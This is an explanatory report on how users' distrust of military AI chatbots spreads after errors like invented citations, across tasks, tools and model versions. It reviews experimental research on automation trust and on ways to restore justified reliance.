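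Orders also push the totals up, whatever people think of the tool. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the letter introducing the platform, "I expect every member of the department to log in", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By early February, all but one of the services had made it their preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy's April deadline brought in more people who had been using something else, and the department has also decided to move Gamechanger, an AI-supported search tool, onto the platform.

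An officer who finds a false citation in Gemini's output can also switch to ChatGPT Mil on the same platform and still count as one user. If she stops asking for citations but keeps asking for shorter paragraphs, she may even remain one of the half million near-daily users. The other 1.2 million or so in Mazol's figures use the platform less, and some of them may have lost faith in it. But many service members repair engines, stand guard or treat patients, and have little paperwork that a chatbot could help with.

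The department could learn much more from records that such a platform would normally keep. It could match each person who reports a false answer with someone of the same rank and job who used the platform equally often, then compare the two groups' requests over the next few weeks. People who report errors are probably already more careful than average, so the comparison would need to start with their use before the report.

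## Does distrust spread to tasks the model does well?

An officer who catches a language model inventing a citation has reason to doubt its other citations. She may also start to doubt its summaries of reports she pastes into the chat, although she has never found a mistake in one. This is transfer of distrust, or lower trust in one task, tool or model version because of an error in another.

If a user doubts a model's summaries because it made an error on another task, her distrust has spread across tasks. If an error by Gemini puts her off ChatGPT Mil, which GenAI.mil also offers, it has spread across tools. If a bad experience with a 2024 model keeps her from trying its successor, it has spread across versions. Any of these can be a sensible precaution or can lead her to give up a good tool.

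### When an error should count elsewhere

An error on one task is evidence about another when the same cause could produce errors on both. The shortage of training text that leads a model to invent a paragraph number also affects other obscure details it produces from memory, such as the equipment of a particular engineer company, so the officer should doubt those too. The shortage matters much less when she supplies the text herself. But training that rewards guessing could also lead a model to fill a gap in a summary, so a false citation is still weak evidence of errors in summaries.

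When a model bases an answer on an outdated manual, users have reason to doubt every tool that searches the same library, whichever company built it. The error doesn't give them reason to doubt a summary of a report they pasted in, because that task doesn't use the library.

Users seldom know the cause, so they have to weigh the possibilities. Suppose the officer sees a 10% chance that the model has a general flaw, which would make it get 20% of citations and 20% of summaries wrong. Without the flaw, it gets 5% of citations and 1% of summaries wrong. She then finds a false citation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

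chance of the flaw = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 4/13, or about 31%

Before the error, she should have expected 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9% of summaries to be wrong. Now she should expect 4/13 × 20% + 9/13 × 1% = 6.8%. The same method works for other evidence she might see.

| What she has seen | Chance of the flaw | Summaries she should expect to be wrong | Citations she should expect to be wrong |
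|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| One false citation | 31% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Two false citations in a row | 64% | 13.2% | 14.6% |
| Three false citations in a row | 88% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| One false citation, then seven sound summaries | 9% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| One faulty summary | 69% | 14.1% | 15.3% |

Some transfer of distrust is therefore justified, but giving up summaries after one false citation is not. If each summary saves her 20 minutes and a faulty one takes two hours to correct, the false citation raises her expected correction time from about 3.5 minutes per summary to about 8, so she still saves time overall. She would lose time only if more than one summary in six were faulty, which she should conclude after three false citations in a row.

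A faulty summary should damage a user's trust in the model's citations more than a false citation damages her trust in its summaries. A sound model hardly ever gets a summary wrong but gets citations wrong fairly often, so a faulty summary is strong evidence of a flaw in the model, and a false citation is weaker evidence.

The result depends heavily on the invented 10%. If she had put the chance of a general flaw at 1%, the false citation would have raised that chance to only about 4%, and the expected share of faulty summaries from 1.2% to 1.7%. Two officers can reasonably disagree about how far to extend their distrust if they disagree about how likely a general flaw is.

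### One faulty gauge on a panel

The oldest experiments on this question used instrument gauges. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, distinguish two ways of trusting several automated aids at once. A person with component-specific trust judges each aid by its own record. A person with system-wide trust treats the aids as a unit, so one unreliable aid lowers her trust in all of them. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, apply the distinction to cars. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may distrust only the cruise control, or the car's other automated systems too.

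In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judging each aid separately. The journal article on the topic, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), came from the Naval Surface Warfare Center and New Mexico State University.

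A person who uses one estimate of reliability for two unequal aids will trust the better one too little and the worse one too much. If one aid is always right, the other is right 75% of the time, and she uses them equally, her combined estimate is 87.5%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Likewise, an officer with one general opinion of a language model will check its summaries more than she needs to and its citations less than she should. A staff that looks only for lost trust would miss the excess trust in citations.

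With just two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system, so it was bound to strongly influence any overall impression. Later experiments made it a smaller part. According to Rice and colleagues, Rice and Geels used four gauges in 2010, with three perfect aids and one imperfect aid that missed failures instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance, but they still treated the aids as a unit under almost all conditions.

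*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was right either 100% or 70% of the time, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. When that aid was faulty, users trusted the other aids less, and false alarms spread distrust more than misses did. An invented fact may likewise spread more distrust than an omission. If users simply judged every aid by the average reliability of all eight, their trust in the seven perfect aids would fall only slightly, because the average would still be about 96%. Any large loss of trust would need another explanation, such as a suspicion that all eight aids came from the same careless maker.

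Rice and colleagues then asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. Participants rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor from −3 to +3. Another 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. They used the same scale to rate the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. In both cases, the researchers found that distrust spread from the failed device to others that participants had been told nothing about.

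The paper calls the effect robust, but the loss of trust differed significantly between devices, which would not happen if people held a single level of trust for the whole aircraft. The main statistical tests combine the failed device with the others, so they do not show how much trust the working devices lost.

Age, gender, income and self-rated knowledge of automation did not predict who lost trust in the healthy devices. The only trait that did was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in the airplane study and 18% in the car study. This suggests that the spread is partly emotional, but it can also be reasonable. The same mechanics maintain an aircraft's oxygen masks and its landing gear, so a passenger who sees one fail has some reason to doubt the other. Nobody in these two studies was operating a real aircraft, and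 the researchers ask whether trained pilots would respond the same way.

### One assistant on three different tasks

A language model is a harder case than a panel of gauges because its tasks can have very little in common. Biswas and colleagues found that participants revised their beliefs about an AI too cautiously within each task, and also measured what carried over between tasks. Participants used one simulated assistant to find grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. Its answers were scripted to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Each person did ten items per task and saw the correct answer after each one. The order of tasks varied.

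Participants carried some of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Two people whose beliefs were 40 points apart after the grammar task would therefore start the picture questions about 12 to 16 points apart, although they were about to use the same assistant on the same questions.

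Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of expectations between tasks as the rational response, but that standard is too strict for a user who thinks the tasks might share a flaw. In the officer's case, one false citation should raise the expected error rate by 3.1 points for citations and by 3.9 points for summaries. Carrying a belief from one task to another can therefore be rational, though it misled participants here because success on one scripted task had no bearing on the next. Some of the link between tasks may also come from people who are optimistic about AI on every task, although the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

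The carryover probably matters in practice, because participants decided whether to hand an item to the AI mainly by how accurate they believed it was. They could correct a mistaken belief within a few items, but an officer who asks for a summary can't tell whether it is right unless she reads the whole report, so an unjustified doubt about summaries could last for months.

A more recent experiment with warnings suggests that people distinguish between tasks to some extent. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 people's views on using language models for health information. One group saw only a generic disclaimer. The others read cards about particular risks. The cards described the risks either in general or for health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce them. Everyone then went through the same five scripted chatbot conversations.

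The cards lowered overall trust compared with the disclaimer (*d* = −0.45), and the health-specific cards lowered it further. The cards changed people's preferences between a language model and web search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but people preferred the language model for emotional companionship whether or not they had read the cards. This fits *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, in which civilian users described adjusting their trust to the stakes. These results are weak evidence about staff work, though, because reading a warning is different from encountering an error, and a lonely person may not care whether a companion's facts are right.

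The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Only those who scored higher on a two-question test of AI knowledge reported more confidence with the cards than with the disclaimer. A headquarters that warns its staff that "models hallucinate" may therefore lower trust in general without helping most officers decide which tasks to keep giving the model.

### What people infer from a single answer

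In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences on a much larger scale. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

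For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television comedy, for example, did not change their estimate for arithmetic. This is good evidence that a single error does not make people doubt everything a model does. Distrust may have spread so easily among the gauges in the earlier experiments because they all did much the same job.

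When people did revise their estimates, errors counted for more than successes. The researchers trained a program on the judgments and used it to predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs of questions. On average, the predicted chance that people would change their minds was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about color was likely to change people's view of how the model would handle a complex chemistry question, but a right answer was not.

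Trust also spread to questions the model got wrong. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out where players would end up after a series of position swaps in a soccer match. People then raised their estimate of its chances on another puzzle with almost identical wording, which it got wrong. Llama-2 also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to pick out which of two short scenarios described something clearly morally wrong.

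These mistaken inferences can make a stronger model less useful to a cautious person. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's predictions. For users willing to rely on a model when they were more than 50% confident in it, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For users who demanded 99% confidence, it had the worst, 0.379, though the best was only 0.392. GPT-4's correct answers had made people too confident about other questions. Current models get far more of these questions right, so failures of this kind should be rarer but more surprising.

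### Why the intuition misleads

People learn which abilities go together by watching other people, and what they learn is a poor guide to language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Vafa and colleagues as showing that people are good at predicting a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model.

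Dreyfuss and Raux, who ran the experiment with the parenting chatbot, also tested this with school mathematics. They gave 414 problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. The problems that people found hard were no harder for the model, but the 911 people who predicted its results expected it to do worse on them. As problems got harder for people, these predictions fell about half as steeply as those that 222 others made about a person. The people predicting the model's results also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

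This reasoning is partly sound. In the officer's calculation too, the error on the easier task was the most worrying, because a sound model rarely makes it. But "easy" there meant easy for the model. People instead judge by what is easy for a person, which did not predict at all how well ChatGPT 3.5 would do a task.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that users who believe a single underlying ability determines performance on every task make all-or-nothing decisions about AI. They expect an AI that outperforms people on one task to outperform them on others, and one that does worse than people on one task to do worse on all of them. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model, these users never settle on using AI for one task and a person for the other, even when that would give the best results.

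The researchers tested the idea with 117 people, who made 60 choices between a human and an AI. Humans succeeded on 78% of problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to use humans for blue and the AI for green. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants ended with that policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything.

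Most people in both groups therefore treated the tasks separately when they had color labels and saw the result of every choice. The researchers had also picked the success rates to encourage overuse, so the experiment shows trust spreading too far. Another experiment, in which the AI started badly on easy problems, would be needed to show whether distrust similarly leads people to dismiss the AI on every task. Chatbots on GenAI.mil have names and answer in fluent, friendly English, so staff probably see something closer to the human-like version.

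A language model can handle one request well and fail at another that looks the same. Economists and management researchers call this a "jagged" frontier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, and notes that a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable.

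An officer would call both "Summarize the attached chapter of FM 3-0" and "Summarize chapter 3 of FM 3-0" requests for a summary. The first request includes the chapter, but the second requires a model without search to reconstruct it from what it learned in training, which is much closer to recalling a paragraph number. If the second summary is partly invented, she may stop asking for summaries altogether, although the first kind of request was safe. A better rule is to sort requests by where the facts come from, because a false citation is strong evidence about the model's reliability on other facts from memory but weak evidence about its reliability on text she supplied.

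This rule is a rough guide inferred from how the models work, and it will sometimes fail. Models occasionally add things to a summary that are not in the supplied document, and a tool that searches automatically makes it harder to tell whether an answer comes from the model's memory or from supplied text. An officer can still apply the rule without knowing how the model was built.

### From one tool to another

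The best evidence on whether distrust spreads from one tool to another comes from civilian government. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Other studies used similar stories.

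| Failure people read about | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (205 people) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Insurance fraud checks, read by people with a technology background (202) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note that the decision makers have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The last two rows come from a single study of 403 people.

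People thought a failure was more likely to recur when an algorithm was at fault than when a person was. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In another study, participants rated a group of algorithms as much more similar to one another than a group of people (5.60 against 4.46). Their scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference to how far they generalized.

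Every participant in the table's studies read about a failure, so the first two rows could simply show that people expect less of algorithms to begin with. The note about differences makes that less likely because it removed most of the gap, which it should not have done if participants distrusted algorithms regardless of what they had read.

The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. In that study, participants rated the likelihood of failure at 5.39 for an algorithm alone, 4.60 for a person and 4.30 for an algorithm with a person in charge. They may have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, as a staff officer might expect of a colleague who has to sign a draft, so the lower rating does not show that they thought better of the algorithm itself.

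Two other studies also suggest that distrust spreads. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that people who watched one algorithm perform badly were less willing to use unrelated ones, according to Biswas and colleagues. They also describe *The AI Double Standard* (2024), in which distrust spread from one harmful AI to AIs in general more than it spread from one badly behaved human to humans in general. That study dealt with moral wrongs, so it is more relevant to a chatbot that deceives its user than to one that gets a paragraph number wrong.

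On GenAI.mil, an officer can see which company's model gave her the false citation, so she can try another. The note that worked for unemployment benefits would be only half true there. Different companies built Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT Mil, but all three are language models trained on large collections of text, and the pressure to guess applies to the whole industry. An invented citation from one is therefore a reason to check citations from the others, but not to assume that they invent citations equally often, since hallucination rates differ even between models from the same company.

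### From a 2024 model to its successor

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether distrust of one version of a language model carries over to the next. This kind of carryover may be the most common way distrust spreads in the armed forces, because many people formed their opinion of chatbots when they first tried one in 2023 or 2024.

A new version of a model often comes from the same company and is trained with similar methods, so it probably still has some of the old weaknesses. But developers also work on the failures that users complain about, and models have improved quickly. An old version's errors are therefore evidence about the new one, but they should count for less with each replacement.

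An officer can allow for a change of model by giving her old tally less weight. Suppose she checked 100 answers from a 2024 model and found 30 wrong. She then checks ten answers from its successor, and all are right. If she counts the old answers in full, she has 80 right out of 110, or 73%. If she counts the 100 old answers as only five, she starts with 3.5 right and 1.5 wrong, and the ten new answers bring her to 13.5 right out of 15, or 90%. She has to judge for herself how much to discount the old answers, but discounting them lets her change her mind after an afternoon of checking instead of a year.

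Trust based on an older version should also weaken after an update. A new version can be better overall but worse at a particular task, so staff who had stopped checking the model's answers to one kind of request should check them again for a while. This is hard to do when the model changes but the name on the screen stays the same.

Dreyfuss and Raux expect distrust to slow the adoption of better versions. When they extended their mathematical model to a technology that improves over time, users who judged AI by human standards adopted it later than they should have, then used it for too much, including tasks that people still did better. If military staffs behave the same way, officers who now refuse to use a chatbot could become its least careful users in a few years.

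### What a military test would need

Most of this evidence comes from students and people recruited online, using language models that were old or simulated. A trial that plants a false citation in half of the officers' drafts could also test whether distrust spreads to summarizing, if all the officers also asked the model to summarize reports they supply. Researchers could compare whether officers who had learned of the error asked for fewer summaries, or checked them more, than the others did.

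The researchers would need to know how good the summaries were to judge whether any change was excessive. Subject experts could assess this by comparing a sample with the original reports. The researchers should also ask each officer beforehand what a false citation would lead them to expect about summaries, much as Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would believe after one more right or wrong answer. That way, they would not judge an officer irrational for acting on an existing suspicion that the same flaw affects both citations and summaries.

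The same trial could test whether distrust spreads to other tools and new versions. After the false citation, all officers would receive summaries from the same model. The researchers would tell some officers that it was the tool they had been using, others that it came from a different company, and others that it was a new version. Since the quality of the summaries would not differ, any difference in use would come from the label. The researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

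Workload may keep people from using a model even for tasks they trust it to do. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes simulations in which 20 students acted as tank gunners while managing a robot and answering spoken questions every 33 seconds. A belt of small vibrating devices pointed them toward targets, and in one experiment it was prone to either false alarms or misses. Earlier research had found that when an aid often misses what it should detect, people watch its task more closely and do worse at their other tasks. An officer who spends 40 minutes checking citations may likewise have no time left to request or read a summary. This would look like distrust in the logs, so a test should record how long people spend on each task and give some of them extra time.

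A study of whether distrust spreads would also need far more people than the tank simulation. Suppose 70% of officers normally keep using the model for summaries, and an error in citations cuts that to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 350 officers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single brigade staff is much too small, but a staff college or GenAI.mil could supply that many.

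## What restores use after an error

An officer who stopped using a language model after it gave a false citation may return to it because she learns how often it errs, gets more control over its output, reads an on-screen apology, or notices weeks of good answers. She may also return because her headquarters buys software that links each claim to its source. Whether her return is good depends on which answers she then accepts.

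Suppose a model gives a user 100 answers, 90 of them right, and after an error she acts on only 45 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. If an intervention leads her to act on all 100, it has restored her trust, but she now acts on 10 wrong answers instead of 5. If it leads her to act on 88 right answers and 2 wrong ones, it has restored justified reliance. Researchers call any such intervention trust repair, but many of their studies measure only trust, so the results don't distinguish between these two outcomes.

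### Telling users how reliable a tool is

A combat identification aid helps soldiers avoid firing on their own side. It sends a signal to the target, and a friendly target's transponder answers. If no answer comes, the aid reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a neutral party or a friend with a broken transponder.

How readily a soldier should treat an "unknown" as hostile depends on how often the aid fails to recognize friends. If 50 of 100 targets are friends and the rest are enemies, an aid that recognizes 90% of friends will report 5 friends and 50 enemies as unknown, so 91% of the unknowns are enemies. An aid that recognizes only 60% of friends will report 20 friends and 50 enemies as unknown, so 71% of the unknowns are enemies.

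Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave 24 people a simulated combat identification task, with and without an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. To measure reliance, they compared each person's tendency to favor one answer over the other with and without the aid. This tendency followed the aid's reliability more closely among participants who had been told how reliable it was.

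That is justified reliance, measured by what people did. But only 12 people received the figure, and the experiment did not test whether it would get someone who had given up on the aid to use it again. Knowing the figure may not be enough either. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief in its reliability did not correlate with reliance.

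Officers would need a separate reliability figure for each kind of task a language model does, because a single average would hide the difference between its summaries and its citations.

Software can also attach a confidence figure to each answer. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) tested this in the Netherlands with 64 civilians and 65 military participants. Everyone watched videos of two house searches, each guided by a different drone. One drone gave plain advice, and the other added a percentage, such as "70% certainty" that the way was clear. Halfway through each search, the drone failed to warn of a thief or a smoking bomb.

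On a six-point scale, both groups trusted the drone with percentages slightly more than the one without (3.62 against 3.36 among civilians, 3.54 against 3.35 in the military group). Civilians also lost less trust in the drone with percentages after the failure, but the military group showed no significant difference in lost trust between the two drones.

Participants could barely use the percentages to tell good advice from bad, because the drone attached 70% to its wrong advice and 75% or 80% to the rest. They also rated their trust without having to decide whether to follow the drone, so the experiment shows higher trust but doesn't show that participants became better at judging when to rely on it.

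### Letting users change the output

People may accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can overrule it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

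| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| First (laboratory) | None | 32% |
| First | Overrule any 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| First | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second (online) | None | 47% |
| Second | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

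Participants who could make only small adjustments to the model's forecasts were about as likely to use the model as those who could make large ones. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned more than those who could not, because they used the model more and it forecast better than most participants.

People in these two experiments chose before they had seen any results. In a third, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group still used the model in some way. Among people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. However, people who could not adjust it had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how badly they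 would do without the model.

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts improved accuracy by getting them to use the model, while the adjustments themselves did little. In the second round, people who could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the model's forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who could change the forecasts as much as they liked were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model were off by 24.5.

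Control over forecasts also makes people more willing to use a source, whatever its quality. In a further experiment, letting people adjust the forecasts raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The claim that control makes people "more tolerant of errors" appears in the abstract of an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, but not in the published abstract.

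Letting users adjust the output may add little for language models, because an officer can already rewrite anything in a draft. The limits on adjustment that improved the forecasts would also do harm here. If four of 20 citations are false, a rule that lets her change only two leaves at least two false ones in the order. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that larger adjustments can improve accuracy when people know something the algorithm does not, as an officer does when she has the manual open.

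### Apologies, explanations and promises

Most research on apologies by machines uses robots. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* by Esterwood and Robert (2023), people worked with a robot that made mistakes and responded with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. The study had 240 participants, and the robot made three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023).

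After the robot made repeated mistakes, apologies, explanations, promises and denials all failed to fully restore people's view of its trustworthiness, including its ability and integrity. The first three did restore the belief that the robot meant well, and denials did worst throughout. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which such responses made a significant difference to trust only after the second mistake. A repair may therefore do little after one error, help after two and fall short after three.

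*When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that the mistakes may also have come too quickly for trust to recover between them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a tool that fails often than about one that fails three times in a year.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people lost more trust when a robot promised to do better and then failed again than when it offered no response. This suggests a risk for chatbots, which often apologize when a user corrects them and can then produce another false citation in the same conversation. A headquarters takes the same risk when it announces that an update has "fixed" hallucinations.

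The house-search experiment tested an apology on both military and civilian participants. After the failure, half of the participants heard the drone blame a faulty camera and add, "I am sorry this put you in danger," while the other half heard nothing. Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points with the apology and 0.34 without it. Military participants' trust rose by about 0.7 points overall, and the apology made no significant difference.

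Some military participants said in a debriefing that people in their organization commonly say "I was wrong" but not "I am sorry". That may explain the result, but Kox and colleagues analyzed students and soldiers separately, and a significant effect in only one group does not prove that the groups differ. The finding is a good reason not to assume that apologies that work on students will also work on soldiers, but it is weaker evidence that those apologies will fail.

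A later experiment, *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), examined how well an explanation can repair trust. In it, 44 students followed a virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, through two simulated reconnaissance missions. In each mission, an explosive went off a few meters ahead. The partner then said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the fastest route to save time. Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5. The Dutch Ministry of Defence funded the work, and one author was at the US Army Research Laboratory.

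| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Good intentions | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose speed | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chose speed | Good intentions | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chose speed | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error almost fully restored ratings of the partner's intentions and integrity, but less than half of the lost confidence in its ability. Claiming to have chosen speed repaired only the ability rating, and only partly, while the rating of the partner's intentions fell further. The results did not differ between human and robotic partners. Every participant heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion.

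An officer who finds a false paragraph number usually doubts the model's ability rather than its intentions. In this experiment, the ability rating recovered least when the partner admitted an error. This is reasonable, because admitting an error doesn't make the next citation more likely to be right.

### Good answers after an error

Trust also recovers when a tool simply works. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Errors lowered trust whether they came early or late, and trust recovered quickly in both cases. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

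Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system perform well are more tolerant of an occasional error. This fits belief updating, in which one error lowers a newcomer's estimate of the system far more than an experienced user's. A student study published by the Berlin University Alliance found instead that trust was higher when the error came early, and found no difference in how closely people followed the advice. If participants rated their trust at the end, the higher trust could be because those who saw an early error had seen more good answers since. The students also wondered whether most participants had noticed the errors.

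Recovery was slower in a trial with a language model. For *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. Each participant also got one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and have some control.

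Trust dropped immediately in all three groups, then recovered along the same curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Every participant had one of the aids, so the trial shows that no aid worked better than the others, but it doesn't show that the aids were ineffective. Participants' trust in the model recovered far more slowly than their ratings of each answer's reliability, and some expressed lasting distrust.

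Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do permanent damage, but the model's record partly justified a slow recovery. The model had been right 67% of the time after three questions, 90% after ten and 95% after 20, so its cumulative accuracy also rose quickly and then flattened. Because a rating of the model has to reflect its whole record, it should recover more slowly than a rating of a single answer, which can rebound on the next question.

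A headquarters could use these findings to protect trust by starting new users on tasks where the model rarely fails. This would make them more likely to keep using the tool after its first mistake, but the effect would be just as strong if the tool were unreliable. Users who saw no errors in their first month might also stop checking the output just before they moved on to harder tasks.

Better performance can restore trust only if users notice it. Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out that people who know less about a subject than a system does may be unable to tell that it has improved, and that improvements often fail to restore trust fully. An officer can check that an updated model's citations are now correct, but she has to read the original reports to see that its summaries leave out less.

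### Linking each claim to its source

The remaining measure is to make errors easier to catch. The contractor ASRC Federal presented a tool for this, HemingwAI, at the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research symposium in spring 2026. HemingwAI works alongside any language model and compares the model's answers with a library of trusted documents.

*HemingwAI* (Adams, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes software that splits an answer into single claims, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. It searches the library for passages that bear on each claim, then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. A small language model also rates whether the answer is complete, relevant and objective. The user sees supported claims in green and contradictions in yellow, and can click through to the source.

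The company tested the tool on Army doctrine, including FM 3-0. Early versions cited the right manual, but users had to search several hundred pages for the passage, so the developers added links to the exact page. In one demonstration, a model expanded the acronym PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". The software marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

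To measure accuracy, the developers used HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 questions and answers labeled for hallucinations. On random runs of 100 examples, HemingwAI was 11% to 21% better at sorting true answers from false ones than Llama 3.2, a small open model, working alone. Llama 3.2 is a weak baseline by 2026 standards. The examples also came with the reference passages needed to check them, which a staff's own library may not contain.

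The tool's "confidence score" is the share of claims that the software could verify, so an answer with 18 verified claims out of 22 scores 81.8%. The score doesn't show whether the other four are true or how important they are, and one of them may be the claim that vehicles can ford the stream. Even a score of 100% shows only that the answer matches the library. The developers note that an answer can repeat a source that is wrong. If the library still held an outdated manual like the one that caused the error at Fort Leavenworth, the software could mark an outdated claim green.

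Even an imperfect detector can save a lot of checking. Suppose a draft order contains 200 claims, 10 of them false, and the detector flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It will flag 8 false claims and 19 true ones. An officer who looks up those 27 will find eight of the ten errors, whereas 27 claims picked at random would probably contain only one or two. At two minutes per claim, this takes her 54 minutes, while checking all 200 would take nearly seven hours. Two false claims remain among the 173 unchecked, so she still has to look up any unflagged claim that could get someone killed if it were wrong.

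These detection rates are invented. The company's own experts judged that HemingwAI's results matched their assessments well, but the pilot did not measure whether users trusted or relied on the model more, or caught more of its errors.

### When restored trust turns into misuse

The main objection to trust repair is that it can turn disuse into misuse. An officer who has abandoned a model loses the time it would have saved her. If an apology brings her back to a model that has not improved, and she stops checking its output, she puts false citations into orders and her mistakes reach other people. Kox and colleagues, who study such apologies, agree that maximizing trust should not be a goal in itself.

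An apology can help when users trust a good tool too little, but it would also raise trust in a tool that doesn't warrant it. A sound measure should increase reliance on a good tool and reduce it on a bad one. In the combat identification experiment, telling users how reliable the tool was did both. Letting users adjust forecasts increased their use of good and mediocre sources alike, and explaining why an aid might err increased reliance even when that was unwarranted.

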